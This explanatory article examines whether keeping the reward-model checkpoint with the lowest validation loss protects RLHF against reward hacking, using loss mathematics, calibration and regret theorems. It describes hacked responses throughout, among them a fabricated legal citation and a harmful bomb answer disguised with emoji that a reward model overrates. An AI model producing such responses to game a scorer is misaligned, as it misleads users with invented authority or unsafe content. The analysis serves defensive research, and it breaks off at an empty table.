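# Choosing reward-model checkpoints by lowest validation loss, and whether the choice resists reward hacking

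## How reward models are fine-tuned and how one checkpoint is kept

A reward model gives a prompt and a response a single score, meant to predict human preference. Developers of language models use reward models because people cannot read and judge the millions of responses that a training run produces. They collect a limited number of human judgments and use them to fine-tune a reward model, which means continuing the training of an existing language model on this new task. They then use the reward model's scores in place of human judgments to train another language model or filter its responses. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

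Fine-tuning a reward model produces several checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Each checkpoint scores responses a little differently. Developers commonly keep the one with the lowest validation loss, which is the loss on preference data outside the training set. This takes little compute, and it is a natural choice if the aim is to predict human judgments. The aim in RLHF is somewhat different, because developers then train a language model towards high scores. That training can lead to reward hacking, where the language model produces bad responses that score well.

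### Preference pairs and the loss

Reward models are fine-tuned on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a judge preferred. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL*, a guide to its training library, gives a simple example in which a user asks for the capital of Germany, the preferred response is Berlin, and the rejected response is Munich. Real pairs are usually much less clear-cut, and two careful judges may well disagree about which response is better.

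The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer on top. The prompt and the response go in together, and the extra layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number. To get from two such numbers to a prediction about a judge, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from the assumption that each response has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, and divides the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r₁, the result is

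P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ, the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of one half. The loss for a single pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the judge's actual choice:

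loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose a reward model scores Berlin at 2.0 and Munich at 0.5, and the judge chose Berlin. The difference is 1.5, so the probability of the judge's choice is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so an average loss near 0.69 means the model has learned almost nothing about the judges' preferences.

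The loss formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, and therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero. *Reward Modeling*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's RLHF library, describes a different change to the loss, an optional margin for each pair that can reflect how much better one response is than the other. Two teams that both report a "validation loss" may therefore have computed slightly different things.

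### Steps, epochs and the three sets of data

At each training step, the software computes the average loss on a batch of pairs and adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. An epoch is one pass through all the training pairs. For their dialogue task, Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on half of a set of about 44,000 examples, in batches of 64, so an epoch took roughly 340 steps.

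Developers usually divide their preference data into three sets:

- training data, from which the model learns;
- validation data, which the model never trains on, and which developers use during the project to compare settings and checkpoints (many papers call this the development or "dev" set);
- test data, which developers leave alone until the end and use to report a final result.

The third set is needed because the lowest of ten validation losses is low partly through luck, so the chosen checkpoint will tend to do slightly worse on fresh pairs. The share of data in each set varies. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) split one of their two reward-model datasets 90/10 between training and validation, and used the split supplied with the other. When training and validation pairs come from the same collection,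 as they do here, they have the same kinds of prompts, responses from the same language models, and labels from the same judges.

Early in a run, the loss falls on both training and validation data. If the run goes on long enough, the training loss typically keeps falling while the validation loss levels off and then rises, because the model has started to fit quirks of the particular pairs it was trained on. According to Lambert, most developers train reward models for a single epoch to avoid this overfitting. Checkpoint selection addresses the same problem.

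### The lowest-loss rule

As a procedure, the rule goes like this:

1. Set aside validation pairs before training starts.
2. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals during the run.
3. Compute the average loss of each checkpoint on the same validation pairs.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the smallest average.

If a run saves four checkpoints with validation losses of 0.62, 0.57, 0.59 and 0.66 (invented but plausible numbers), the rule keeps the second because its loss is lowest. The choice depends only on these losses, so it doesn't account for how the checkpoints would score kinds of responses that are absent from the validation pairs.

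Popular software makes it easy to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, the reference page for the training class in its widely used Transformers library, lists an option called load_best_model_at_end. This option and evaluation during training are both off by default, so a user who changes nothing ends up with the last weights. If a user turns both on without naming a metric, the software keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss, because loss is the default metric. The company's reward-model trainer inherits these settings, at least in version 0.8.6 of its RLHF library. NVIDIA's guide lets the user choose the metric and gives the loss on a named validation set as its example.

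Other defaults also determine which checkpoints the rule can choose from. The Transformers class trains for three epochs and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps by default. With these settings, a run the size of the dialogue runs above would last about 1,030 steps and pass only two saving points, leaving the rule little to choose from. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* also describes a mode that keeps only the best checkpoint so far by the chosen metric. This saves disk space, but nobody can later check whether a discarded checkpoint was better in some other respect.

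Eisenstein and colleagues report using the validation set to choose the best checkpoint along training, though their appendix does not name the metric. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned reward models for three epochs as baselines for RewardHackBench, a benchmark of misleading answers, and selected checkpoints by "lowest validation loss". Tamber and colleagues trained reward models to withstand manipulated text and used the same criterion to choose their medium training strength, rather than a checkpoint. Three papers and some library defaults show that researchers select by validation loss, but not how common this is, and companies that train the largest models may well do something else.

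### What developers do with the chosen checkpoint

There are two standard uses of a reward model, and both change the responses that it has to score.

In best-of-n, a language model (the policy) produces n responses to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but the kept responses are no longer typical of the policy. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. It compares how likely each kept response is under the new distribution with how likely it is under the original policy, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over responses from the new distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For best-of-n, the KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Going from 16 samples to 64 therefore requires generating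 four times as many responses but moves the distribution only modestly further from the policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely in future. To stop the policy from drifting without limit, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, so that training maximises

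average reward − λ · KL(policy, initial policy).

With λ = 0.1, a policy at a KL of 10 from its starting point incurs a penalty of 1, so the drift increases the objective only if the average score has risen by more than 1. A small λ allows a lot of drift. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reinforcement learning reached much higher KL values than best-of-n.

The validation pairs stay fixed throughout, so the responses the reward model scores in use differ from those the developer tested it on. Some of this distribution shift exists before any optimisation. In the dialogue data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, the responses came from a language model with 52 billion parameters, whereas their policy was a different, smaller model. A KL penalty does not help with that part of the shift, because it keeps the policy close to its own starting point rather than to the model that produced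 the preference data.

The rest of the shift is towards responses that the reward model overrates, because any reward model scores some responses too high and others too low, and both uses favour high scores. This happens through selection alone and doesn't require the policy to intend to cheat, though Tamber and colleagues' comparison of the policy to an adversary of the reward model is a fair description of the pressure.

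*Helping or Herding?* shows how large the effect can get. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue preference data were lists, and the share was similar among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against any one of three of the reward models, roughly half of the policy's outputs were lists. A format with a small weight in the validation average can therefore make up half of what the reward model later has to judge, although the increase in lists does not by itself establish that quality fell.

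### Hacked responses, gold reward and overoptimisation

A hacked response is one that a person has written, or an optimisation process has found, to score higher with the reward model than a better response. Liu and colleagues give a legal example in which a tenant who has withheld rent over mould and broken heating faces eviction and asks about possible defences. The good answer, which they call the gold response, explains the defences and the steps to take. The hacked answer covers much of the same material in the same style, but adds a citation to a case called *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, with volume, page and year. They describe the added authority as fabricated or unsupported. To a reader who can't check the citation, the hacked answer looks at least as careful as the gold response. A reward model that has learned to associate citations with quality may score it higher, and we can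 measure directly whether a particular model does.

Hand-built pairs like this test a reward model for errors that somebody anticipated. To see what happens under optimisation, researchers need a standard of quality that is separate from the reward model in use. This standard is called the gold reward, and the experiment treats it as the true score. Human judges could provide it, but an experiment may need a very large number of judgments, so the gold reward often comes from a much larger reward model. Overoptimisation begins when a higher score from the reward model in use comes with a lower gold reward.

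Eisenstein and colleagues observed this in a task where the policy summarises Reddit posts. They trained policies against single reward models of 220 million parameters, their smallest size, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and scored the results with a larger reward model:

| KL penalty λ | Gold reward of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 |
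| 0.01 | −1.78 |

Weakening the penalty raised the summaries' scores until λ fell to about 0.1. At the weakest penalty, the summaries scored far below those from the policy with the strongest penalty. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the gold reward was still rising at λ = 0.01, so the turning point depends on which reward model is used in training. This comparison is between model sizes and doesn't show whether two checkpoints of the same model would differ in the same way.

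The gold reward in this experiment comes from a larger model and is fallible. That model matched the human label on 79.5% of the validation pairs for this task, compared with 65.8% for the smallest models. It was also trained on the same preference data as the models it scored, so it could make the same mistakes. The researchers found more reward hacking when they scored with a separate language model that had not been trained on that data.

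### The question

Among the checkpoints of one fine-tuning run, does the one with the lowest validation loss also resist hacked responses best?

Resistance to reward hacking can be measured in two ways. The first is the gold-preference rate, the share of pairs of gold and hacked responses in which a checkpoint scores the gold response higher. The second is to optimise a policy against the checkpoint and record how high the gold reward gets and when it starts to fall. A checkpoint could do well on one measure and badly on the other, because a policy may find errors that the pairs don't cover.

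Checkpoints of a single run share their starting weights, training data and random seed, and differ only in how long they have trained. A direct test would measure the validation loss and the resistance to reward hacking of every checkpoint in the run, then compare the two rankings. Studies that compare reward models of different sizes or from different seeds vary something other than training time, so they provide only indirect evidence for a developer choosing between step 500 and step 1,000 of one run.

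## What the validation loss measures and what it leaves out

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss protects against reward hacking only if checkpoints with lower loss also make fewer errors on hacked responses. But the loss combines many scores into one number, so it can fall for several reasons. A later checkpoint may rank more pairs correctly, or it may rank them as before and change only the gaps between their scores. It may also have improved on a common kind of pair while getting worse on a rare one.

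### Ranking and the size of the score gaps

A reward model's accuracy is the share of validation pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that the judge preferred. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, whereas the loss also depends on the gap between the scores, because the sigmoid turns that gap into a probability that the judge prefers the higher-scored response. A gap of 1.1 corresponds to a probability of 75%, and a gap of 4 to 98%.

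A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to judges' choices match how often judges make those choices. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct.

High confidence is risky with preference data because people often disagree about which response is better. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) put typical agreement between annotators at 60–75%, and they imitated this by flipping 25% of a gold reward model's labels. An error rate of 25% is towards the high end of what those agreement rates imply. Two annotators who each mislabel a quarter of pairs at random would agree on 62.5% of them, while 75% agreement would mean that each mislabels about 15%.

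Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly by the true preference, always with the same gap d, and a share q of the labels is flipped at random. Its expected loss is

(1 − q) · ln(1 + e^(−d)) + q · ln(1 + e^d) = ln(1 + e^(−d)) + q·d.

With clean labels, q is zero and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With flipped labels, the term q·d eventually grows faster than the first term shrinks. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 1 − q, where the gap is ln((1 − q)/q). For q = 0.25, this gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the loss is 0.562 nats (natural-log units). This is the label-noise floor, the lowest expected loss any model can have on these labels.

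| Gap on every pair | Loss with clean labels | Loss with 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.10 | 0.288 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.627 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.018 |

Every row except the first describes a model that ranks perfectly. On the noisy labels, however, the model with gaps of 4 has a much higher loss than a model that gives every response the same score, so the lowest-loss rule would reject the perfect ranker. The same happens whenever the gaps exceed about 2.4. Real checkpoints mix wide and narrow gaps, so the contrast is rarely this stark.

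### Why the loss can rise while accuracy holds or improves

For a correctly ranked training pair, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−d)), which falls whenever d grows. So once a model ranks most of its training pairs correctly, further training can reduce the training loss just by widening the gaps. Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers can likewise lower the loss by becoming more confident after they classify nearly all their training images correctly. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) similarly explains that the loss reaches its minimum only when the probability of every training label is exactly 1, which would require infinitely large weights.

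Widening the gap between the two scores in a validation pair raises the loss much more when the ranking is wrong than it lowers it when the ranking is right. For example, widening the gap from 1 to 3 adds 1.74 to the loss on a wrongly ranked pair but subtracts only 0.26 on a correctly ranked one.

An early checkpoint might rank 70 of 100 validation pairs correctly, with a reward gap of 1 on every pair, while a later one ranks 73 correctly, with a gap of 3 on every pair. The average loss is 0.613 for the early checkpoint and 0.859 for the later one, so choosing by lowest loss selects the early checkpoint even though the later one ranks more pairs correctly.

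Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its test loss rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%, and the lowest validation loss and the lowest validation error came at different epochs. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) report in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that label noise makes the mismatch worse. They trained image classifiers on versions of one dataset with roughly 0%, 17% and 40% wrong labels. As the noise increased, the loss overfitted much more sharply than the error did. The middle version is about as noisy as preference data seems to be, judging by the agreement rates above.

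Reward models show at least the first half of this pattern. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters and found that they began to overfit after one or two epochs. Developers can't tell from a rising loss alone whether a model is ranking responses less accurately or only becoming more confident, so they should plot accuracy as well.

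### Separating calibration from ranking

There is an exact way to divide the loss. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, start from a known result that the expected loss of a classifier is the sum of two terms:

expected loss = calibration error + refinement error.

For a reward model, f is the predicted probability that the judge makes a given choice, and c is the share of pairs with the same f in which the judge does make it. The calibration error is the average KL divergence between c and f, which is zero when the two always match. The refinement error is the average entropy of c, the uncertainty left about the judge's choice once the model's prediction is known. In the table above, with a quarter of the labels flipped, the refinement error is 0.562 for every gap except zero. At a gap of 4, the remaining 0.456 of the loss is calibration error.

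Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error equals the lowest loss one can reach by relabelling the model's probabilities after training. This suggests a way to estimate it. For each checkpoint:

1. Compute the score gaps on the validation pairs.
2. Multiply all of them by one positive number β, and find the β that makes the loss lowest.
3. Record the loss at that β, and keep the checkpoint for which it is lowest.

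The second step is called temperature scaling. In the example with 100 pairs, the best β is about 0.85 for the early checkpoint and 0.33 for the later one. After scaling, their losses are 0.611 and 0.583, so the later checkpoint now has the lower loss.

Berta and colleagues tracked both errors during training and found that they reached their minimums at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss was best for neither. On three image datasets, choosing the epoch by validation loss after temperature scaling gave a lower final test loss than choosing by plain validation loss, even when they applied temperature scaling to both chosen models. On tabular data, this method helped on most of the larger datasets, and the results on small or easy ones were noisier. Ranjan and colleagues also found that temperature scaling realigned the loss and error curves, and that models trained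 for more epochs needed more scaling.

These experiments are on classifiers, but there is reason to expect something similar in reward models. Berta and colleagues analyse a simple linear classifier in which the refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while the calibration error also depends on its length. A typical reward model also ends with a linear step, which multiplies the model's internal representation by a weight vector to get the score. A longer vector in the same direction widens every gap between scores without changing any ranking. The parallel is only approximate because fine-tuning also changes the internal representation.

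Refinement error also differs somewhat from ranking error. Two checkpoints with equal accuracy can differ in refinement if one has its widest score gaps on pairs it ranks correctly, while the other's widest gaps fall at random. The loss after scaling therefore uses more of the information in the scores than accuracy does.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of published reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. The better-calibrated models usually picked more accurately. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The models differ in size, data and training method, so the correlation among checkpoints of one run could be weaker or stronger.

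### How the size of the gaps affects the policy

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the top-scored response unchanged. The models with gaps of 1.10 and 4 therefore select the same responses, although their losses on noisy labels are 0.562 and 1.018. The calibration part of the validation loss is irrelevant to best-of-n, and a rule that includes it can only make the choice of checkpoint worse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that learning the reward up to a strictly increasing transformation is enough for optimising responses in general.

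That argument is less convincing for reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty. The policy that maximises average reward minus λ · KL gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the initial policy) · e^(score / λ).

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this formula to show how much the scale of the scores matters. Suppose a judge would prefer one response to a reference response with probability 0.99, and another with probability 0.999. Both are very good by this standard, and few readers would notice a difference. But with λ = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by ten. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such responses apart. If it can't, much of the shift reflects noise.

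The same formula applies to the two models in the table. With λ = 1, the first model's gap of ln 3 triples the odds of the higher-scored response over the lower-scored one, and the second model's gap of 4 multiplies them by about 55. Training on the second model with λ = 1 is equivalent to training on the first with λ = 0.27. Reducing λ by this factor can do little harm or a lot, depending on its starting value, as in the summarisation runs by Eisenstein and colleagues described earlier.

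The lowest-loss rule gives some protection to a developer who keeps λ fixed, because it avoids overconfident checkpoints, which would push the policy further from its starting point. The developer could get the same protection by choosing the checkpoint that ranks responses best and dividing its scores by the right constant, or by tuning λ separately for each checkpoint. Neither remedy helps with a model that is well calibrated on most responses but overconfident about one kind.

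### The mix of pairs in the validation set

A validation loss is also an average over different kinds of pairs. Suppose a share p of the validation pairs sets a gold response against a hacked one, and the rest are general preference pairs. Then

L = (1 − p) · L_general + p · L_hacked,

where L_general and L_hacked are the average losses on the two kinds. Consider two checkpoints with these (invented) losses:

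| Checkpoint | General pairs | Hacked pairs | 5:1 mix | 3:1 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.438 | 0.4425 |

The rule keeps A when the validation set has five general pairs for every hacked pair (p = 1/6) and B when it has three (p = 1/4). The checkpoints are the same in both cases, so the choice changes only because the composition of the validation set does.

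To find where the choice switches, write Δ_general for B's disadvantage on general pairs (0.03 here) and Δ_hacked for its advantage on hacked pairs (0.12 here). B has the lower total loss if p · Δ_hacked > (1 − p) · Δ_general, which rearranges to

p > Δ_general / (Δ_general + Δ_hacked).

In this example, the threshold is 0.03 / 0.15 = 20% hacked pairs, or one hacked pair for every four general pairs. If B's disadvantage on general pairs were 0.01, the threshold would be about 8%.

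With no hacked pairs in the validation set, p is zero and the rule keeps A even if its loss on hacked pairs is 2 or 3. In practice p is probably close to zero, though ordinary preference data may include a few hacked pairs by accident. Without such pairs, the rule can favour a resistant checkpoint only if the checkpoints that do better on general pairs also do better on hacked ones.

The ratios in the table come from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on 157 hacked pairs mixed with either 471 or 785 general pairs. Those are the training mixes, but the formula depends on the validation mix, which Liu and colleagues do not give. A developer who writes up such an experiment should report both mixes.

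Adding hacked pairs to the validation set does not settle the matter, because L_hacked is an average too. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers 13 types of hacked response, and two of the published models they tested show how much an average can hide:

| Share of pairs in which the gold response scores higher | InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 types | 70.0% | 74.2% |
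| Invented legal sources | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| Missing caveats | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| Answers to a slightly different question | 58.2% | 85.8% |

A law firm worried about invented citations should prefer the first model, even though the second has the better average. These figures are gold-preference rates for different models, but averaging the loss over the same 13 types could hide similar differences between checkpoints.

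L_hacked can also fall without an improvement in ranking. If one checkpoint scores a hacked response 2 points above the gold response and a later one scores it only 0.5 points above, the loss on that pair drops from 2.13 to 0.97, but best-of-n still selects the hacked response over the gold one.

### Rare errors with high scores

The validation loss weights each pair equally, whether or not its responses would ever score highest. Optimisation favours high-scoring responses, so an error matters much more if it gives a response a high score.

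Suppose one in a thousand of a policy's responses has a flaw that the reward model rewards, scoring these responses 1 point above ordinary responses to the same prompt when it should score them 1 point below. If the validation pairs come from the same policy, about 0.2% of them contain a flawed response. The error adds exactly 1 nat to the loss on each of those pairs, or about 0.002 to the average loss. Differences this small between checkpoints could easily be due to chance in a validation set of typical size.

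A flawed response is among the candidates, and therefore wins, for 1.6% of prompts in best-of-16 and 6.2% in best-of-64. With reinforcement learning at λ = 0.1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e^10, or about 22,000, and the share of flawed responses under the optimal policy rises from 0.1% to 96%. An actual training run may stop well before reaching the optimal policy, and the policy has to produce some flawed responses before training can make them more common. With thousands of samples per step, it will probably produce some early on.

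Zhu and colleagues describe how a reward model can learn an error like this from the standard loss. They reduce the problem to three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The training data compares the first and second responses 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, the training loss keeps falling however far the third response's score rises above the first's. A policy trained on these scores ends up producing the third response, whose true reward is 0.

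If training stops when the wrong gap is 5, the error adds about 0.003 to the expected loss on validation pairs drawn in the same proportions, because only about one pair in a thousand involves the third response. Many validation sets would contain no such pair. The expected loss does eventually become large as the gap grows, but by then the policy may long have been producing the wrong response.

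Replacing the loss with accuracy would not solve this, since accuracy is an average over the same pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. On their dialogue and Reddit tasks, the standard deviation of validation accuracy within each group of 25 was below one percentage point, but two models with different pretraining seeds picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. Some of these responses may have been near-ties, but models with other pretraining seeds also scored the chosen responses markedly lower than the model that had picked them, which suggests that part of each high score was error. Checkpoints from one run should differ less, because they share a pretraining seed.

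### When the rule should work

Zhu and colleagues note that if the comparisons come from a fixed distribution, the scores that minimise the training loss converge to the true rewards as the number of comparisons grows. This theorem assumes that judges choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and that every response appears in enough comparisons. With enough data of this kind, the correct reward model has the lowest loss, and there is no conflict between general and hacked pairs. Practical cases vary in how closely they meet these conditions.

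The validation pairs should resemble the responses that the reward model will score in use. They resemble them fairly closely if the developer applies best-of-4 to the same policy that produced the preference data, because the KL divergence from the original policy is at most 0.64 nats. The match is much worse after thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, unless the developer collects new comparisons during training. Resemblance on average may not be enough either, since a kind of response that is rare in the validation set can still get the highest score.

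The labels should also be clean, but the type of noise matters more than the amount. Random label flips raise the lowest achievable loss and shrink the score gap that achieves it, but as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the model with the lowest loss still ranks answers correctly. Consistent mistakes are more harmful. If 60% of judges prefer an answer with an invented citation because they don't check it, the model with the lowest loss scores that answer 0.41 points higher than the honest one. A checkpoint that resisted this hack would have a higher validation loss, making the rule less likely to select it.

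Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is best suited to ordinary overfitting. The quirks of individual training pairs do not recur in other data, so a model that fits them tends to do worse on new pairs of every kind. The losses on general and hacked pairs should then start to rise at about the same step, and stopping there helps with both. Berta and colleagues note that models trained in a single pass over the data are often close to calibrated. The loss and the ranking are therefore less likely to be best at different checkpoints in a one-epoch run than in the three-epoch runs by Liu and colleagues or the five-epoch runs by Coste and colleagues.

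Many hacked responses, however, rely on patterns that do recur. If answers with citations are usually better in the collected data, that pattern will appear in both the training and validation pairs. A checkpoint that relies more on citations will predict the judges' choices better and so have a lower validation loss, but it will also be more likely to give a high score to a response that cites an invented case.

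## Whether low average error limits the damage from optimisation

A reward model can have a low validation loss and still make a harmful error if the error is rare enough. The harm depends on how strongly the developer optimises against the model's scores. Theorists have proved that a sufficiently small average error guarantees a good policy, but also that an average error that looks small by ordinary standards can still allow a very bad policy.

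### Regret and error-regret mismatch

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, measure the damage by regret. If J(π) is the average gold reward of a policy π, its regret is

Reg(π) = (best J − J(π)) / (best J − worst J),

which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They measure the reward model's error as the average distance between its score and the gold reward on the data distribution, divided by the range of the gold reward. An error-regret mismatch occurs when this error is low but the policy that maximises the scores has high regret.

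A data distribution is defined as safe, for an error ε and a regret L, if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a regret below L. A single reward model that meets the error limit but leads to a regret of L or more therefore makes the distribution unsafe, even if training is very unlikely to produce that model.

Fluri and colleagues' positive theorem assumes that the data distribution gives every response some probability. For any L above zero, there is an ε small enough to make the distribution safe. Suppose there is a single prompt, the gold reward runs from 0 to 1, and the policy picks a response that is worse than the best one by at least L. The reward model must have scored the worse response at least as high as the best, so its errors on the two add up to at least L. If every response has a probability of at least p_min, the average error is then at least p_min · L,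 so an average error below that rules out such a choice. The general bound, for tasks with many steps, also contains p_min and L, and they show that it is tight up to a factor of √2.

For language models, p_min is far too small for this to help. A response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of about 37%, has a probability of about e^(−100), or 4 × 10^(−44). To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below about 4 × 10^(−45), which no validation set could confirm.

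The negative theorem fixes ε in advance. A data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its responses have a total probability below ε in the data. Collecting different data cannot help if at least 1/ε policies have regret of at least L and no two of them share a response, because every data distribution is then unsafe. With ε = 0.01, this requires a hundred separate kinds of bad response. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one kind makes up 1% of the data or less, and a reward model can be badly wrong about it.

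Fluri and colleagues also show that when a reward model's error is small by their measure, many common training losses are small too. A reward model with a low loss can therefore still lead to high regret.

### A counterexample

Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper describes a chatbot that users ask how to build a bomb. The reward model should prefer refusals, but a harmful answer can come in many styles, including one that puts a cat emoji in place of every space. With invented numbers, the mismatch arises as follows:

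1. In the data for this prompt, 90% of responses are refusals, 9.99% are harmful answers in plain text, and 0.01% are harmful answers with emoji. The gold reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any harmful answer.
2. The reward model scores refusals and plain harmful answers correctly, but gives the emoji answers a score of 2.
3. Its average error is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002, or 0.02% of the range of the gold reward.
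4. The policy that maximises the score produces only emoji answers. Its gold reward is 0 and its regret is 1.

A KL penalty gives only limited protection. With λ = 0.1, the optimal policy still gives emoji answers 71% of the time. If the reward model scored these answers at 3, its average error would rise only to 0.0003, but the optimal policy would give them more than 99.99% of the time.

A response with original probability p needs a score advantage of λ · ln(0.9/p) to become as likely as a refusal. This advantage grows slowly as p shrinks, whereas the response's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to p. A rarer response therefore needs less average error to overcome the penalty, although it is also harder for the policy to find.

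Fluri and colleagues prove that, in RLHF with a KL penalty, a reward model can predict judges' choices to within ε while the policy that is optimal for that model has a regret of at least L. The theorem assumes that the preference data come from the initial policy and that this policy gives every response a nonzero probability. It also assumes that each prompt has at least one response with a sufficiently low probability and a gold reward below (1 − L) · max + L · min, where max and min are the highest and lowest gold rewards for that prompt. These conditions are plausible for language models, which give almost all possible texts a tiny probability.

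A weaker positive theorem also covers penalised training. If the initial policy is not already optimal for the penalised objective and every response has some probability in the data, a small enough error guarantees that training improves on the initial policy. The trained policy may still be far from the best one.

These are worst-case results. Fluri acknowledges in the summary that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many observed failures of RLHF have this cause. The theorems cover all reward models with a given error, while a developer chooses among perhaps ten checkpoints. They show that a low error does not guarantee that a checkpoint is safe, but they do not show that a checkpoint with a higher error would be safer.

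### How large the rare errors can be

In the counterexample, the reward model gives a rare response a score outside the range of the gold reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how often such extreme scores occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. If a reward model's scores on the initial policy's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL stays close to zero. It does so by assigning a probability of about c/t to a response with a very large score t. This raises the average score by about c, however large t is, and the KL shrinks as t grows. If the gold reward is light-tailed, so that errors alone produce the extreme scores, such a policy is no better than the initial one.

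If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the policy's average gold reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in a 7-billion-parameter reward model called Starling. Its scores on 16,000 generated responses were roughly normal, which means light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average score. These results are reassuring about Starling, but they concern scores rather than errors, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. For example, a citation may raise the scores of good and bad answers by different amounts.

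### A bound for best-of-n

Best-of-n can change the policy only so much, and this gives a useful guarantee when n is small. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that it returns a response y, assuming no two responses have the same score:

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Here F(y) is the chance that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is the original probability of y, and the difference between their nth powers is its probability under best-of-n. Since neither F(y) nor F⁻(y) exceeds 1, the second difference is at most n times the first, so best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely. The same limit follows without the formula, because a response must appear among the n samples to be selected.

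Let e be the average absolute error of the reward model on the policy's own responses. Among n samples, call the one with the highest score A and the one with the highest gold reward B. Choosing A instead of B loses

gold(B) − gold(A) ≤ |error on B| + |error on A|,

because A's score is at least as high as B's. Both A and B come from a best-of-n selection, one by score and the other by gold reward. The average error on each is therefore at most ne, and the expected loss is at most 2ne.

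The factor of 2 is unnecessary. If A and B are different samples, their errors are two of the n errors, which sum to ne on average. If they are the same sample, the loss is zero. The table uses e = 0.01 and gold rewards from 0 to 1. Its last column gives the actual loss in an example where 99% of responses have a gold reward of 0.8 and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are flawed responses with a gold reward of 0, which it scores at 1.

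| n | 2ne | ne | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
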